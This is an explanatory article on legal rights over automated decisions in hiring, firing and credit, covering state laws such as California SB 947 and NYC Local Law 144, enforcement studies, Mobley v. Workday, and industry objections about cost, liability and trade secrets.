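| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a person gets |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | Rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 | Notice, explanation and an opt-out, with exceptions |
| California, SB 947 | Signed; takes effect on 1 July 2027 | Notice and human review for workers fired or disciplined mainly by software |
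| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Notice and disclosure |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Notices to applicants start on 1 October 2027 | Name and purpose of the tool, the kinds of data and how it assesses them |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Notice, and protection from discriminatory effects |
| Texas, TRAIGA | In force since 1 January 2026 | Protection from intentional discrimination |
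| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Notice ten business days ahead, and published yearly bias audits |

Colorado has scaled back its rules the most. Its original 2024 law would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and assess the risks. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. The state replaced the law in May, before the original took effect. Illinois proposed detailed rules on what its notices must contain, then withdrew them within three weeks.

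Connecticut's notice will probably be the most useful to applicants, because it names the tool. Someone in Kistler's position would at least know which company to ask. Since October, Connecticut employers also can't cite their use of software as a defense against a discrimination claim.

California's SB 947 gives workers protections that none of the hiring laws give rejected applicants. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) reports that an employer relying mainly on AI to dismiss or discipline someone must have a human check the decision against other information, such as personnel files. The worker must also receive a description of the data used and the name of a person who can explain further.

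Borrowers gain little from the state rules. California's privacy law exempts much of the data lenders use, because federal credit reporting and financial privacy laws already cover it.

### Whether the rights work in practice

People who dispute errors in their credit reports often succeed. In the FTC's 2012 study, specialists helped people look for errors, and about four in five of those who disputed a potentially important one succeeded. People who complained through the CFPB have done worse. In January 2022, it reported that the three national credit bureaus had provided relief in under 2% of the complaints covered in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus suspected that credit repair firms had filed many of the complaints, so the fall doesn't prove that the bureaus were ignoring genuine errors.

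Data brokers are worse at answering access requests. For the 2025 study of California's privacy law, researchers sent requests to all 543 brokers registered in the state, and more than 40% never replied. Some of those that did reply asked for personal details they did not already hold, so people had to give these brokers more data to see their own profiles.

New York City's law shows how little a notice requirement achieves when enforcement is weak. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether it does, so a missing audit doesn't prove a breach. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called enforcement ineffective, partly because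 the city had sent complaints to the wrong place. The city had found one possible breach among 32 companies, but the auditors rechecked them and found at least 17. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), the city began to investigate on its own initiative in 2026 and issued its first real fines.

A lawsuit can uncover more than an access request, but slowly. In Mobley v. Workday, which began in February 2023, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday might be able to withhold bias tests that its lawyers had commissioned, though the underlying data on how the tools perform remained available to the applicants. The court has also allowed a claim that the tools penalise gaps in employment that reflect medical leave, which would make the gap a proxy for disability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November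 Workday asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 applicants suing over age discrimination. If Workday succeeds, the applicants would have to sue individually, which few people would do over one rejected application.

### The industry's objections

Software can produce the kind of explanation the Court of Justice described, so only contested cases need a person. A small loan or a €10 phone contract earns too little to cover an hour's review of every refusal. But if 2% of refused applicants asked for an hour's review at $40, the cost would average 80 cents per refusal.

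Liability is a stronger objection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and the California law that Kistler also invokes allows $10,000 or more per person. A supplier that wilfully left out a form for 100,000 applicants could owe at least $10 million under the federal Act even if every score was sound. Suppliers therefore have good reason to want legislators to write new rules, as Polenberg proposes, rather than have a court apply a law from 1970.

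Companies also argue that explanations would give away trade secrets. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that a company can show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides case by case. National law can't rule out access in advance. Companies may exaggerate how much of a score has to stay secret. SCHUFA, which once fought to protect its weights, introduced a score in 2026 that uses 12 published criteria, and people can add up the points themselves.

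Explaining how a score works need not make it useless, though some people could game it, for instance by changing their email address. FICO has long published the rough weights of its score, including 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed, and lenders still find it useful. Most people can improve on those two measures only by paying on time and owing less. Secrecy is easier to justify for signs of fraud, such as email addresses containing numbers, because fraudsters could stop using them.
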